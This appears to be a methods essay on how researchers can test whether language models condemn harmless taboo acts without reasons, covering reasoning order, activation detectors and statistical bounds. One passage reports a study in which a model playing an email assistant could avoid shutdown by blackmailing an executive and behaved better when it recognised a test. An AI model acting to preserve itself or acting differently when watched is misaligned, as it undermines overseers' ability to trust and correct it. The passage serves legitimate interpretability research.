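An unchanged verdict is hard to interpret. The model may give harm no weight, or it may have overlooked the edit, as the small models tested by Schröder and colleagues often did. It may also have answered "wrong" almost 100% of the time before the edit, which left little room for a rise. If the software reports the probability of each answer, the researcher can compare odds instead of percentages. A rise from 99% to 99.9% multiplies the odds of "wrong" by about ten, as does a rise from 50% to 91%. A researcher who sampled only 100 verdicts would probably miss the first change.

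### Reading what the model writes

Written reasoning can reveal a harm inference even when the answer is a single word. Readers have to separate harms that the model asserts from harms that it mentions and dismisses. For example, a model accepts the proviso if it writes "They used two forms of contraception, so pregnancy isn't a concern", but resists it if it writes "Pregnancy is still possible". Counting the word "pregnancy" would treat both responses alike, so people should classify at least a sample of the reasoning.

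It also matters whether the model gives its reasons before or after the verdict. Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, compared both orders in 640 trolley problems about whom a driverless car with failed brakes should save. The problems varied in the number of people in each group and in details such as their age, gender and social status.

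Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted the models' reasons into 16 kinds. Eight concerned consequences, such as saving more lives, and eight concerned duties, such as treating everyone equally. Each model's score is the share of its reasons that concerned consequences minus the share that concerned duties, so a model scores +1 if all its reasons concerned consequences and −1 if they all concerned duties.

| | Average score | Score in dilemmas about age | Score in dilemmas about gender | How often models saved the larger group |
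|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning before the decision | +0.052 | +0.364 | −0.143 | 79.2% |
| Explanation after the decision | +0.230 | +0.576 | −0.003 | 64.1% |

In Samway and colleagues' study, reasoning before the decision had an average score of +0.052, which means that about 52.6% of the reasons concerned consequences. Duties had the larger share only in the dilemmas about gender and social status. In explanations after the decision, the share for consequences rose to 61.5%. These averages show a clear shift towards consequences, as the abstract says, but they don't support its claim that reasoning before the decision tends to favour duties.

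If models do the same with harmless-taboo scenarios, they will mention harm more often when they explain a verdict afterwards than when they reason first, and some of those mentions will be justifications. That is a reason to trust the earlier reasoning more. Samway and colleagues also found that reasons given before a decision correlated more closely with what models decided, though they note that this can't establish causation.

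Two features of the experiment limit the comparison. The order changed the decisions as well as the reasons, so the later explanations partly explained different choices. Somebody dies whichever option the model picks, so a model that mentions death is only repeating the prompt, whereas with Julie and Mark it would have to add the harm itself. The classification would also need to change, because Samway and colleagues count protecting the vulnerable as a duty, although it can express a concern about harm.

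### How much written reasoning leaves out

Even reasoning that comes before the verdict may omit what influenced it. Samway and colleagues cite Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Paul and colleagues (2024), who found that models do not consistently base their answers on the reasoning they write.

A more recent paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), compares what Anthropic's Claude models write with their internal activity. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose between goals such as improving animal welfare and keeping food cheap. The researchers then inserted the rejected option as if it were the model's own answer and let the model continue. In 88% of cases, it argued for that option. Yet just after the inserted answer, its internal activity contained a strong signal for the word "BUT". This signal was much weaker when the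 researchers inserted the option the model preferred.

When a test inserts "It was wrong" as the model's verdict and then asks why, a model that would have judged the act acceptable may still produce a fluent list of harms, with no sign that its own verdict would have been different.

Another of their experiments gives a rough estimate of how often a model's written reasoning omits something that influenced its behaviour. Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an executive. Its written reasoning described the situation as a test in 71% of runs. When the researchers suppressed its internal signals for words such as "fake" and "fictional", this share fell to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs. Recognising the test had therefore influenced the model's behaviour, but in 29% of the ordinary runs its reasoning didn't mention a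 test. The true omission rate could be lower, because the model may not have recognised the test in all of those runs. The estimate also covers only one influence on one model, and models might omit harm in a taboo story more or less often.

A researcher could add a harm to the story and measure how often the model's reasoning omits it when it affects the verdict. Suppose that a model condemns Julie and Mark in 60% of runs, and in 90% when the narrator adds that their mother found out and became ill (invented figures). If the addition never turns a condemnation into an approval, at least (90 − 60) / 90, or one third, of the condemnations in the second version depend on it. If the reasoning mentions the mother in only 20% of all the condemnations in that version, at least 13% of them depend on a harm that the reasoning leaves out. Inferred harms probably go unmentioned more often than stated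 ones, since the model can't copy them from the story.

### Training a detector on ordinary stories

As a model processes text, it represents each word or word fragment at each of its layers as a long list of numbers, *h*. Researchers can search these lists for a pattern that distinguishes stories with harm from stories without it. A simple detector takes the average *h* for each group and subtracts one from the other:

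*v* = mean *h* (harm) − mean *h* (no harm).

After scaling *v* to length 1, the researcher multiplies it by the *h* of a new story, number by number, and adds the products. A high total means the new story resembles the harmful ones in this respect. She trains the detector on ordinary stories about cyclists, landlords and cooks, then applies it at the end of the Julie and Mark story, before any question.

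*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* used this technique to build a separate direction for each of five moral concerns, including care and sanctity, in 14 models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Each concern had about 200 one-sentence scenarios. The paper compared these with about 200 scenarios in which someone breaks a mere social convention, which keeps a direction from capturing only the fact that somebody broke a rule.

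They then applied the directions to Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern. In the seven models without assistant training, every direction separated posts about its concern from comparison posts better than chance, but the paper states only that the AUC was above 0.55. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen post about the concern scores higher than a randomly chosen comparison post, so guessing would give 0.5. The researchers also picked the layer at which each direction worked best. A detector this weak might reveal an average difference across hundreds of stories, but its score for a single story would be very weak evidence.

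Adding a direction to a model's internal activity changed its answers to a questionnaire about its moral priorities. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and moral concern, the score for that concern rose and fell roughly in proportion to the amount added. Within the range used, scores on a general knowledge test fell by at most 2.25 percentage points in the 11 models checked. The researchers didn't test whether adding a direction also changes a model's verdict on a story.

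### Telling believed harm from taboo words

A detector can give the Julie and Mark story a high score without the model having inferred any harm. If training text often mentions incest alongside abuse, the word alone may produce activity like that of a harmful story. Text about preventing harm can also produce such activity. In one version of Llama 3.1, *Tracing Moral Foundations* linked care to an internal feature that responded to health and disease prevention. One text that activated it was about keeping a child free of cavities. A mention of contraception, or a statement that nobody was harmed, might also activate such a feature.

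The control is to vary the taboo and the harm separately. The researcher writes taboo stories in which harm clearly occurs and others in which it clearly doesn't, and does the same without a taboo. She also writes texts that contain the taboo words but no taboo act, such as one in which two students read about the history of incest laws in a library. The scores could look like this (invented figures, out of 100):

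| Text | Detector that responds to believed harm | Detector that responds to taboo words |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary story, harm stated | 80 | 80 |
| Ordinary story, no harm | 10 | 10 |
| Taboo story, harm stated | 85 | 88 |
| Taboo story, harm explicitly denied | 15 | 82 |
| Students read about incest laws | 12 | 75 |
| Original story of Julie and Mark | 60 | 80 |

Both detectors pass a test on ordinary stories, but only the first justifies treating the score for Julie and Mark as a sign of inferred harm. The explicit denial may score high because the detector is responding to the words or because the model infers harm despite the denial. The library text helps distinguish these explanations. Nobody in it does anything that could harm a family, so a high score there suggests that the detector is responding to the words.

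The texts should also match in length and emotional tone. The scenarios in *Tracing Moral Foundations* averaged between 12 and 15 words in every category, and care (−0.07), sanctity (−0.03) and social conventions (+0.01) had similar scores on a standard measure of sentiment. Comparing averages is a good check, but it can miss differences between individual scenarios.

Harm and wrongdoing usually occur together in ordinary stories, so a detector trained on those stories may respond to wrongdoing rather than harm. It would then give the Julie and Mark story a high harm score because the model represents their actions as wrong. The training stories should therefore include harm without wrongdoing, such as a landslide that breaks a hiker's leg, and wrongdoing without harm, such as a lie that nobody believes.

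### Removing the signal

A detector that passes these checks shows at most that the model represents harm. To learn whether this affects the verdict, the researcher removes the signal while the model computes its answer:

*h*′ = *h* − (*v* · *h*) *v*,

where *v* · *h* is the detector's score. If condemnations of Julie and Mark then fall from 95% to 50%, harm was probably contributing to the verdict. If they stay at 95%, the model may condemn the siblings for another reason, or the detector may have found only part of what it represents about harm.

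The change could also have damaged the model's ability to condemn anything. So the researcher should check that the model still condemns a harmless lie, still recalls the story correctly, and no longer expects the siblings to suffer. Removing a random direction of similar strength should not change the verdict. Together, these results would be much stronger evidence of a harm inference than a prediction of estrangement alone.

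### Reading words that the model has not written

Gurnee and colleagues developed a method that doesn't need a set of training stories. Their Jacobian lens estimates which words a pattern of internal activity makes the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later. For each layer ℓ, they measured how a small change in the activity at one position alters the final layer at that position and later ones, and averaged this over 1,000 texts:

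*J*<sub>ℓ</sub> = average of ∂*h*<sub>final, *t*′</sub> / ∂*h*<sub>ℓ, *t*</sub>, for all positions *t*′ ≥ *t*.

Multiplying *J*<sub>ℓ</sub> by the model's activity and converting the result into word scores gives a ranked list of words the model is ready to use, even if it never writes them.

For example, they gave Sonnet 4.5 the unfinished sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they replaced the signal for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated middle step, such swaps produced the intended new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

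One of their examples is close to what an acceptance check needs. A user wrote that all their pain was gone after taking Tylenol. When the dose was a dangerous 8,000 mg, the lens showed "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" while the model was still reading the message. When it was a normal 1,000 mg, the lens showed "safely" and "safe". The two messages differed only in the dose, so alarming words can't explain the difference. In the version of the model without assistant training, the lens showed no safety assessment for either message at that point.

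This method is usable for harmless-taboo scenarios, with some additions. A researcher could read the lens at the end of the story and look for "regret", "trauma" or "pregnant", then do the same for the paragliding story and the version that denies harm to everyone. If "harmed" and "unharmed" are each a single unit in the model's vocabulary, she could then replace the first with the second and see whether the verdict changes. Researchers outside Anthropic can't do this with Claude, because its internals are private, but they can use open models. *J-Space*, an article published on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on one.

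The story should come before the question. Gurnee and colleagues found that placing a question before a passage changed which words the lens showed while the model read the passage. Models of this kind process text in order, so a question placed after the story can't affect their activity while they read the story.

An explicit denial such as "Nobody is harmed" may also make "harmed" appear in the lens. In another experiment, a concept appeared more often when the model was told to ignore it than when it was given no instruction, and just mentioning the concept could have nearly as strong an effect as asking the model to focus on it. Adding the same denial to the paragliding story shows how much of the signal comes from the denial's wording. The lens lists words without grammar, so if it shows "sister", "hurt" and "never", the model may expect Julie to be hurt or may have concluded that she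 never was.

If the lens shows no harm words, that is only weak evidence that the model accepts the provisos. The original lens covers only concepts that the model's vocabulary expresses as a single unit, so it could miss "drifting apart". It also misses much of what models do automatically. When Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and swapped the internal signal for "Spanish" with the one for "French", the model said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish.

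Condemning incest may be similarly automatic for a model that has read thousands of condemnations. Harm could then influence the verdict without appearing in the lens, and swapping the harm words would have no effect. The Spanish result also complicates the use of story continuations, because a model can rely on different information to continue a text than to answer a question. For example, it might write that Julie and Mark were unhappy for the next ten years without using that unhappiness to reach its verdict.

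## When does a condemnation count as having no reason behind it?

A condemnation counts as having no reason behind it only if the respondent accepts that the act did no harm and has no other objection to the act, such as a belief that siblings have a duty to each other. Even then, the respondent may have a reason that the researcher didn't find. Nobody appears to have sorted a language model's verdicts this way, so the procedure below is a proposal, and all its figures for models are invented.

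### Four combinations of belief and verdict

A model can accept or reject the stipulation that nobody was harmed, and it can condemn or approve of the act.

| | Condemns the act | Approves of the act |
|---|---|---|
| **Accepts the stipulation** | The harm that the stipulation excludes doesn't explain the verdict. Risk, duty, character or a general rule might, or there may be no reason. | The verdict fits the no-harm-no-foul principle, but the model might also approve of a harmful version. |
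| **Rejects the stipulation** | The model has a reason available. It may or may not have condemned the act for that reason. | Expecting harm is not enough to make this model condemn the act. |

Only the top left cell can contain moral dumbfounding, and how many respondents fall in it depends on how wide a range of harms the acceptance check covers. In the second study by Royzman and colleagues, two students condemned Julie and Mark while accepting that their relationship would be unharmed. Neither student accepted that there would be no bad consequences for anyone, so the cell was empty on that wider question.

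A respondent can also use "wrong" to report other people's views, as one man in the third study did with "not OK". A model trained on human writing could easily do the same. Researchers should therefore ask the model for its own judgement and, in a separate copy of the conversation, ask it how most people would judge the act.

### Jacobson's objection

The philosopher Daniel Jacobson, in *Moral Dumbfounding and Moral Stupefaction* (2012), objected that readers have plenty of reasons to condemn these acts even if nobody comes to harm. As Royzman and colleagues summarise him, almost every standpoint in Western moral philosophy supplies one. Three of them bear directly on Julie and Mark:

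- **Duty.** A deontologist, who holds that some acts are wrong whatever their results, can say that siblings owe it to each other not to have sex.
- **Character.** A virtue ethicist judges what an act reveals about a person. Jacobson called the siblings' behaviour "reckless and licentious", and students in earlier studies called it impulsive and irresponsible.
- **A general rule.** A rule-utilitarian asks which rules do the most good if people generally follow them. She can condemn the siblings for breaking a rule that protects families, even though this breach did no damage.

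Jacobson also discussed Jennifer, who eats part of a donated body. He argued that fewer people would donate if they learned what she had done. An author can stipulate that nobody finds out, but a reader can still support a rule against eating donors because the rule keeps people willing to donate.

Some readers may even think Jennifer wronged the dead donor. Royzman and colleagues cite an experiment in which the psychologist Jesse Bering asked undergraduates about the mental state of a man who had just died in a car crash. Even students who said that consciousness ends at death agreed that he knew, at some level, that he was dead. Students might find such a belief too childish to mention to an interviewer, and an acceptance check that covers only living people would miss it.

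Jacobson's objection shows that a respondent who accepts that nobody was harmed may still have a reason for condemning the act. It doesn't show that any particular respondent has such a reason. A philosopher can construct an argument from duty for almost any condemnation, even if the person condemning the act never thought of it, so the researcher has to ask respondents for their reasons.

### Asking a model about the no-harm-no-foul principle

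Royzman and colleagues had students choose between the no-harm-no-foul principle and the statement that breaking a moral norm for fun is inherently wrong. They varied the order of the two statements and added a third to catch students who weren't paying attention. The students chose before rereading the story, so that their reaction to it wouldn't affect their general view.

A researcher can give a model the same choice between principles in a conversation without the story. She should also give it in a fork of each run, so that she can match the principle the model chooses to its verdict in that run. If the model favours the no-harm-no-foul principle in 80% of the conversations without the story but only 40% of those with it, the story is influencing the answer.

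The pair of statements is too general to use alone. A respondent may think that breaking most norms is fine if nobody gets hurt but still believe in a specific duty between siblings. She would probably choose the no-harm-no-foul statement, and the researcher would wrongly record that she has no duty-based reason. Additional items should name specific reasons, for example "Siblings have a duty not to have sex with each other, even if nobody is harmed." Others should cover character, the general rule, and the risk of harm at the time.

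These items have the opposite fault, because a model may agree with any principle that sounds respectable. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* cites earlier research that found gaps between the abstract principles models endorse and their judgements of concrete cases, as well as evidence that models adapt their justifications to who seems to be asking. *Reasoning or Rhetoric* (2026), a study of 13 models, found that some gave justifications typical of mature moral reasoning for choices typical of a less mature stage. It offers the hypothesis that training teaches models the style of moral argument without the reasoning behind it.

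The researcher should therefore check whether the model applies its principle to harmless acts that have nothing to do with incest:

| Kind of reason | A harmless test case |
|---|---|
| Duty | A woman promised her dying father that she would visit his grave every year. She stops going, and nobody ever knows. |
| Character | A man alone at home laughs at a recording of a stranger's funeral. |
| General rule | A man secretly votes twice in an election that his candidate wins by 10,000 votes. |

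A model that condemns all three cases doesn't judge by the no-harm-no-foul principle, whatever it says about the principle in the abstract. If it approves of all three and appeals to duty only for Julie and Mark, the duty looks more like a reason it made up for that case. This isn't conclusive, since duties between siblings may be stronger than the duty to keep a promise to the dead.

The general question should be asked in a separate copy, without the test cases. When McHugh and colleagues asked people to rate activities that could harm the participants, those who answered before reading about boxing and contact sports were harsher than those who answered afterwards. The examples apparently reminded people of risks they accept.

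### Is "incest is wrong" a reason?

Many people, when asked why they condemn Julie and Mark, reply that incest is wrong. Researchers have to decide whether to count this as a reason. In the largest study by McHugh and colleagues, 88 of 502 people admitted that they had no reason. Another 50 gave only unsupported declarations or tautologies in their written answers. Counting them too would raise the rate of dumbfounding from 17.5% to 27.5%.

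The argument for counting "incest is wrong" as a reason is that it can serve as a premise: incest is wrong, this was incest, so this was wrong. The premise also applies to every other incestuous couple, so it goes beyond the verdict on this one. Royzman and colleagues have some evidence that people mean it this way. In their third study, 20 of the 53 students made declarations of this sort, and these students were more likely to say four weeks later that breaking a moral norm is inherently wrong (*p* = 0.009). If the test included all 53 students, the correlation is about 0.36, which is moderate, so some of the declarations may have had no such belief behind them.

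McHugh and colleagues reply that stating an intuition is different from giving a reason for it. If somebody finds incest wrong and can't say why, "incest is wrong" only reports the intuition in general form. They add that in their earlier interviews, people who made such declarations spent similar shares of the time laughing and in silence as people who admitted having no reason. This is weak evidence, though, because a person with a firm rule may also find that rule awkward to defend. McHugh and colleagues adopted their opponents' view when counting the 88 and left the declarations out.

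Philosophers disagree about a related question: whether a moral principle helps to explain why an act is wrong. On a common view, the principle and the facts of the case explain it together. Berker, in *The Explanatory Ambitions of Moral Principles*, argues that the facts alone explain it. Take the principle that breaking a promise makes an act wrong, other things being equal. If breaking the promise is enough to make the act wrong, the principle adds nothing to the explanation. If the principle means only that promise-breaking and wrongness always go together, it doesn't explain anything, because two things can go together without one explaining the other. Berker concludes that principles summarise many particular explanations.

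That gives McHugh and colleagues less support than it first seems to. On Berker's account, "incest is wrong" is a summary, while "they are brother and sister" could be the whole explanation. Yet "because it's incest" states much the same fact, and McHugh and colleagues call that kind of answer tautological. Berker's argument is also about what makes acts wrong, and a false or redundant principle can still lead someone to a verdict. In *Reasons and Moral Principles*, Väyrynen draws the relevant distinction between reasons that justify something and reasons that explain it.

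Researchers should treat "Incest is wrong" as a possible reason and test whether it guides the model's verdicts. They can prompt the model to state the rule precisely, in a separate conversation that doesn't contain the story, and then give it borderline couples: an adopted brother and sister who grew up together, or half-siblings who met at thirty. If the stated rule covers only blood relatives but the model condemns the adopted pair as often as it condemns blood relatives, the rule isn't guiding its verdicts. If the verdicts follow the rule, it may be guiding them, although the model could also have learned both from the same texts. Until such tests exist, researchers should report results both with and without these declarations counted as reasons.

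### A worked example

Suppose a researcher runs the story of Julie and Mark 200 times and forks each run to ask for the verdict, the acceptance check and the principles. All figures are invented.

| Step | Runs left | Share of all 200 runs |
|---|---|---|
| The model condemns the act | 140 | 70% |
| Remove 90 runs in which it rejects a proviso | 50 | 25% |
| Remove 30 runs in which it endorses a principle that doesn't depend on harm | 20 | 10% |

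A researcher who skipped both checks might report that the model condemns a harmless act without reason 70% of the time. With both checks, the figure drops to 10%. Most of the drop comes from the acceptance check, so a researcher who can ask only one set of extra questions should use that check for this model.

The final figure depends on how she counts declarations. If 12 of the 30 principled runs offered nothing beyond "incest is wrong" and she counts that as restating the verdict, the figure would be 32 runs, or 16%.

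In some of the remaining 20 runs, the model may also have had a reason that no question covered, such as a religious prohibition. Random sampling may also have produced an unrepresentative answer. If a model gives a rejecting answer with probability 90%, asking once will record acceptance in about one run in ten. The researcher can reduce such errors by asking each question in several copies of the same run and averaging the answers.

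### Why 200 runs are not 200 people

The 20 runs left after filtering all come from one model that gives this combination of answers about 10% of the time, so they are not like 20 people who share an unusual combination of views. They also give no information about other models.

The combination of answers may not reflect a single state of mind, in whatever sense a model has one. If the model answers without written reasoning, two answers from the same run are no more connected than two answers from different runs.

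Comparing the condemning runs with the approving runs shows whether this has happened. In the example, the model accepted the provisos in 50 of its 140 condemning runs, or 36%. If it also accepted them in 21 of the 60 approving runs, or 35%, belief and verdict are practically unrelated, and the 25% in the table is just the condemnation rate (70%) multiplied by the overall acceptance rate (about 36%). If it accepted them in 54 of the 60 approving runs, or 90%, belief and verdict are related. This can happen when the model writes out its reasoning and the researcher forks the run after it.

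A varied set of stories gives a broader picture of one model, but its answers may vary less than a researcher expects. *Reasoning or Rhetoric* reports that all 13 models were almost mechanically consistent across dilemmas, unlike people. Testing several models helps more, though models trained on much the same text aren't independent of one another.

### When belief and verdict come from separate conversations

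A researcher who can't fork conversations has to ask for verdicts and beliefs separately, and learns only how often the model condemns the act and how often it accepts that no harm occurs. These two rates still limit how often acceptance and condemnation can occur together.

Let *c* be the share of runs that condemn and *a* the share that accept the stipulation. The overlap, meaning the share that would do both, lies between

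max(0, *c* + *a* − 1) and min(*c*, *a*).

Suppose that another model condemns the act in 70% of runs and accepts the stipulation in 60%. It can do both in at most 60% of runs, because it accepts the stipulation in only 60%. For the lower limit, suppose it accepts the stipulation in every run where it approves of the act. Those make up only 30% of runs, so it must both accept and condemn in at least 60% − 30% = 30%. If the model's verdicts and beliefs were unrelated, it would do both in 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% of runs, but we can't tell from the two rates whether they are unrelated.

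Sampling error widens the range a little. With 200 runs in each set, the lower limit has a standard error of about 5 points.

Adding the principle question makes the limits much less informative. If the model holds the no-harm-no-foul principle in a share *n* of runs, the lower limit for all three together is max(0, *c* + *a* + *n* − 2). With *n* = 50%, the sum is negative, so the lower limit is zero, and the upper limit is 50%. The same three rates therefore fit both a model that never condemns without one of these reasons and one that does so in half of runs.

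A researcher can narrow the range by using several wordings of the story and calculating the limits separately for each. Here the 70% and 60% are averages over two wordings:

| | Condemns | Accepts | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First wording | 90% | 30% | 20% to 30% |
| Second wording | 50% | 90% | 40% to 50% |
| Average | 70% | 60% | 30% to 40% |

The range shrinks from 30 points to 10 because the researcher now knows which verdicts and beliefs came from the same wording. If the rates were the same under both wordings, knowing this would not shrink the range.

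### Removing too many cases

A strict filter can also discard real cases of moral dumbfounding. In the worked example, the researcher removed 90 runs because the model rejected a proviso. But the model may have condemned the act first and then inferred the harm from its own verdict, as people sometimes do. If this happened in all 90 runs, and the model held no other relevant principle in any of them, then 110 condemnations out of 200 had no reason behind them when the model made them. The rate would be 55% instead of 10%.

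Whether any of the 90 runs are genuine cases depends on what "without reasons" means. Royzman and colleagues use it to mean that the respondent has no reason available, and by that definition removing all 90 is correct. McHugh and colleagues use it to mean that the verdict doesn't rest on a reason, and by that definition some of the 90 may be genuine cases. The second definition is more useful to a researcher who wants to know what produces a model's verdicts.

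McHugh and colleagues' remedy was to exclude people only if they had also mentioned the reason in their own words. This remedy would work poorly for models, because their written reasoning can leave out things that affect their behaviour. A model might condemn an act because it inferred harm but never write that inference down, and the researcher would then count the run as reasonless.

Changing the story is a better remedy. The researcher adds an explicit statement that nobody is ever harmed and confirms that the model now accepts it. Suppose the model accepts it in every run, and condemnations fall only from 140 to 120. Most of the condemnations evidently didn't need the harm inference. If the model also cites no other principle in 48 of the 120, the reasonless rate for this version is 24%. This method doesn't exclude any runs because of a belief that may have played no part in the verdict.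 The model could still have a reason that the questions missed, and the added statement could have changed the verdict in some other way.

Butterfill also doubts strict filters because they address a different question from the original study's. Haidt and his co-authors predicted more dumbfounding for harmless taboos than for stories with obvious harm, and Royzman and colleagues didn't test that comparison. Comparing stories is useful with models too, because faults in the questions should affect both stories. But a story with obvious harm makes a poor comparison under this filter, because every respondent who believes the story has a harm-based reason. The filter would therefore exclude everyone, whatever produced their verdicts.

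The woman who stops visiting her father's grave is a better comparison because she breaks a promise but no taboo, and nobody is hurt. If the filter leaves 10% of runs for her story and 10% for Julie and Mark's, the remaining condemnations probably have little to do with incest. Some human results also support this interpretation. Butterfill notes that in samples from India and from the Middle East and North Africa, the story that produced the most dumbfounding was a trolley problem, which explicitly includes a death.
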